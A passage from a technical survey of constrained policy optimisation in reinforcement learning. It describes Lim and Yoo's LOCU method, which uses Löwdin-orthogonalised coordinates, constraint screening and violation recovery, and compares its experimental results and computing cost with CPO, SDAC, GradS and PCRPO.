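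The method gives weight to the second gradient only when its estimate is too low, so the errors no longer cancel over many updates. Larger batches reduce the bias. Calculating the weights from a separate batch would remove the correlation but would need more data. Fixed weights don't have this problem, and neither do multipliers that change slowly, because a single batch hardly affects them.

### LOCU's coordinates

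LOCU, which Lim and Yoo published in October 2026, is meant to make CPO's small problem easier to solve accurately. The name stands for Löwdin-orthogonalised constraint updates and refers to a technique that Per-Olov Löwdin devised in 1950 for molecular calculations.

Near-parallel gradients work poorly as coordinates, because a small error in a vector can greatly change how much of each gradient it seems to contain. Perpendicular coordinates avoid this problem. Gram–Schmidt, the usual way to construct them, keeps the first vector's direction and makes each later one perpendicular to those before it, so errors accumulate along the sequence and the result depends on the order of the vectors. Löwdin's technique adjusts all the vectors at once. If two vectors of equal length are 37 degrees apart, Gram–Schmidt turns the second by 53 degrees, while Löwdin's technique turns each by 26.5 degrees.

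LOCU measures lengths and angles by their effect on the action probabilities. It puts the natural gradients of the reward and the costs into a matrix S and calculates their inner products, O = SᵀFS. The new directions are the columns of

E = S O^(−1/2)

In these coordinates the trust region is an ordinary ball. The solver starts with the best step for the reward, adds any limit that this step would break, and repeats until all the limits hold.

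Lim and Yoo's theorem shows that a change of coordinates doesn't change the problem. With exact arithmetic and the same gradients, LOCU would take the same step as any other exact method for CPO's problem. Its advantage must come from smaller numerical errors, and from what it does before solving the problem and after a constraint violation.

### Screening and recovery

Before solving the problem, LOCU removes limits that the step can't reach. If ν_k is the length of a cost's gradient, a step in the trust region can raise that cost by at most ν_k√(2δ). With δ = 0.001 and ν_k = 2, that is about 0.09. Under the straight-line model, a cost with a remaining allowance of 0.1 can't break its limit in this update, so dropping that limit is harmless.

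LOCU also drops costs whose gradients are nearly zero. This avoids dividing by tiny numbers, but a violated cost gets no correction if its gradient is that small.

Costs with nearly parallel or nearly opposite gradients share one coordinate, although the solver still enforces each cost's limit. Under Lim and Yoo's bound, if gradients count as similar at a cosine of 0.9, the responses of two grouped costs, scaled by their gradient lengths, can differ by up to 45% of the largest response possible in the trust region. This bound is looser than Lim and Yoo suggest when they call the effect on the step negligible.

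If any limit is broken, LOCU ignores the reward and calculates the shortest weighted average of the violated costs' gradients. It then searches for the step that goes furthest in that direction without breaking the limits that still hold. The direction alone would lower every violated cost, but keeping within the other limits can change the step, so a violated cost may still rise. LOCU doesn't rescale the gradients before averaging them, so the direction also depends on the costs' units.

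### Lim and Yoo's tests of LOCU

The results for LOCU come from Lim and Yoo's own experiments, with five training seeds per task. On the circle tasks with two limits, LOCU met both limits with all three agents. Among the methods that did so, it had the highest return with the ball and the drone.

When the ball task was made harder by raising the minimum speed, LOCU's return fell by about 21%, compared with 26% to 49% for the other methods. It also fell by about 21% when near-copies of the limits were added, up to nine in total. The other methods lost 13% to 32%, some less than LOCU, but they often broke limits.

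On legged robots with the same three kinds of limit that Kim and colleagues used, SDAC's update did as well as LOCU. It did worse on the two-legged robot with six limits, where it gave almost no weight to the limits that most needed correction. Lim and Yoo also gave the full problem to Clarabel, a modern general-purpose solver, but this helped only partly. Clarabel reported an inaccurate solution in just 2 of about 24,900 updates, so solver failures can't explain the poor results. It came closest to matching LOCU when it worked in LOCU's coordinates, but it still broke some limits.

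A larger test added two looser copies of each of the six limits, making 18. LOCU earned about the same reward as with six and met all 18 at the end of training. Screening kept the problem small, with the solver enforcing an average of 9.5 limits per update in the first fifth of training and 4.9 in the last fifth. Because the 12 extra limits were looser copies, this test is better evidence of how LOCU handles redundant limits than of how it would handle 18 different ones.

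Other results are less favourable to Löwdin's technique. When Lim and Yoo added noise to the robot's observations, Gram–Schmidt generally did better than Löwdin's technique if it processed the costs in their original order, but worse if the order was random or reversed. The original order happened to put the loosest limits last, where the errors accumulate. The advantage of Löwdin's technique is therefore that it doesn't require knowing a good order. Screening and grouping also seem to matter a lot. Without Löwdin's technique, LOCU learned more slowly than CPO but caught up on return late in training. When screening and grouping were removed too, some runs ended with less than half of LOCU's usual return.

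Lim and Yoo acknowledge that LOCU has no guarantee of reaching the best policy overall. Its analysis covers one update at a time.

### Computing cost and remaining settings

Every method in the table needs the reward gradient and K thresholds. The third column leaves out the learning algorithm's ordinary settings, and the last column shows how many kinds of cost the method's original paper combined in one task.

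| Method | Cost gradients per update | Settings | Kinds of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | K | Trust region size | 1 |
| SDAC | K | Trust region size, margin ζ | 3 |
| GradS | K | Cutoffs σ and κ, multiplier settings | 3 |
| PCRPO | 1 | Trust region size, two thresholds around each limit | 1 |
| LOCU | K | Trust region size, cutoffs for similar and near-zero gradients, damping | 6 |

The number of settings mostly doesn't grow with K. PCRPO's thresholds can be fixed percentages of each limit, and GradS can use the same multiplier settings for all the costs if their scales are similar. LOCU's results also seem to depend little on its exact settings. Lim and Yoo tried similarity cutoffs of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on the task with nine limits and got nearly the same final returns. When they made the damping much weaker and changed two other numerical settings at the same time, the reward rose slightly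 but the differences between runs increased.

Computing the separate gradients takes most of the time. Each natural gradient requires repeated passes through the batch, and the number of natural gradients grows with K. Comparing the gradients takes about K² inner products, which take much less time. In Lim and Yoo's first implementation, going from 2 limits to 9 increased LOCU's training time from 17 to 25 minutes, while a multiplier method based on TRPO stayed at 16 to 17. In a second version that processed the costs in parallel, going from 6 limits to 15 added only 25 seconds to a run of about 10 minutes.

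Kim and colleagues measured longer times on a four-legged robot with three limits: 8.4 hours for SDAC, 16.4 for a multiplier method and 2.0 for CPO. These differences reflect how often each algorithm updates its networks and whether it reuses old data, as well as how it handles constraints.

These robots had small policy networks, with two hidden layers of 128 or 512 units, so storing a gradient for every cost takes little memory. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient at two bytes per parameter takes 14 gigabytes. Storing seven, one for the reward and one for each of six costs, would take 98 gigabytes.
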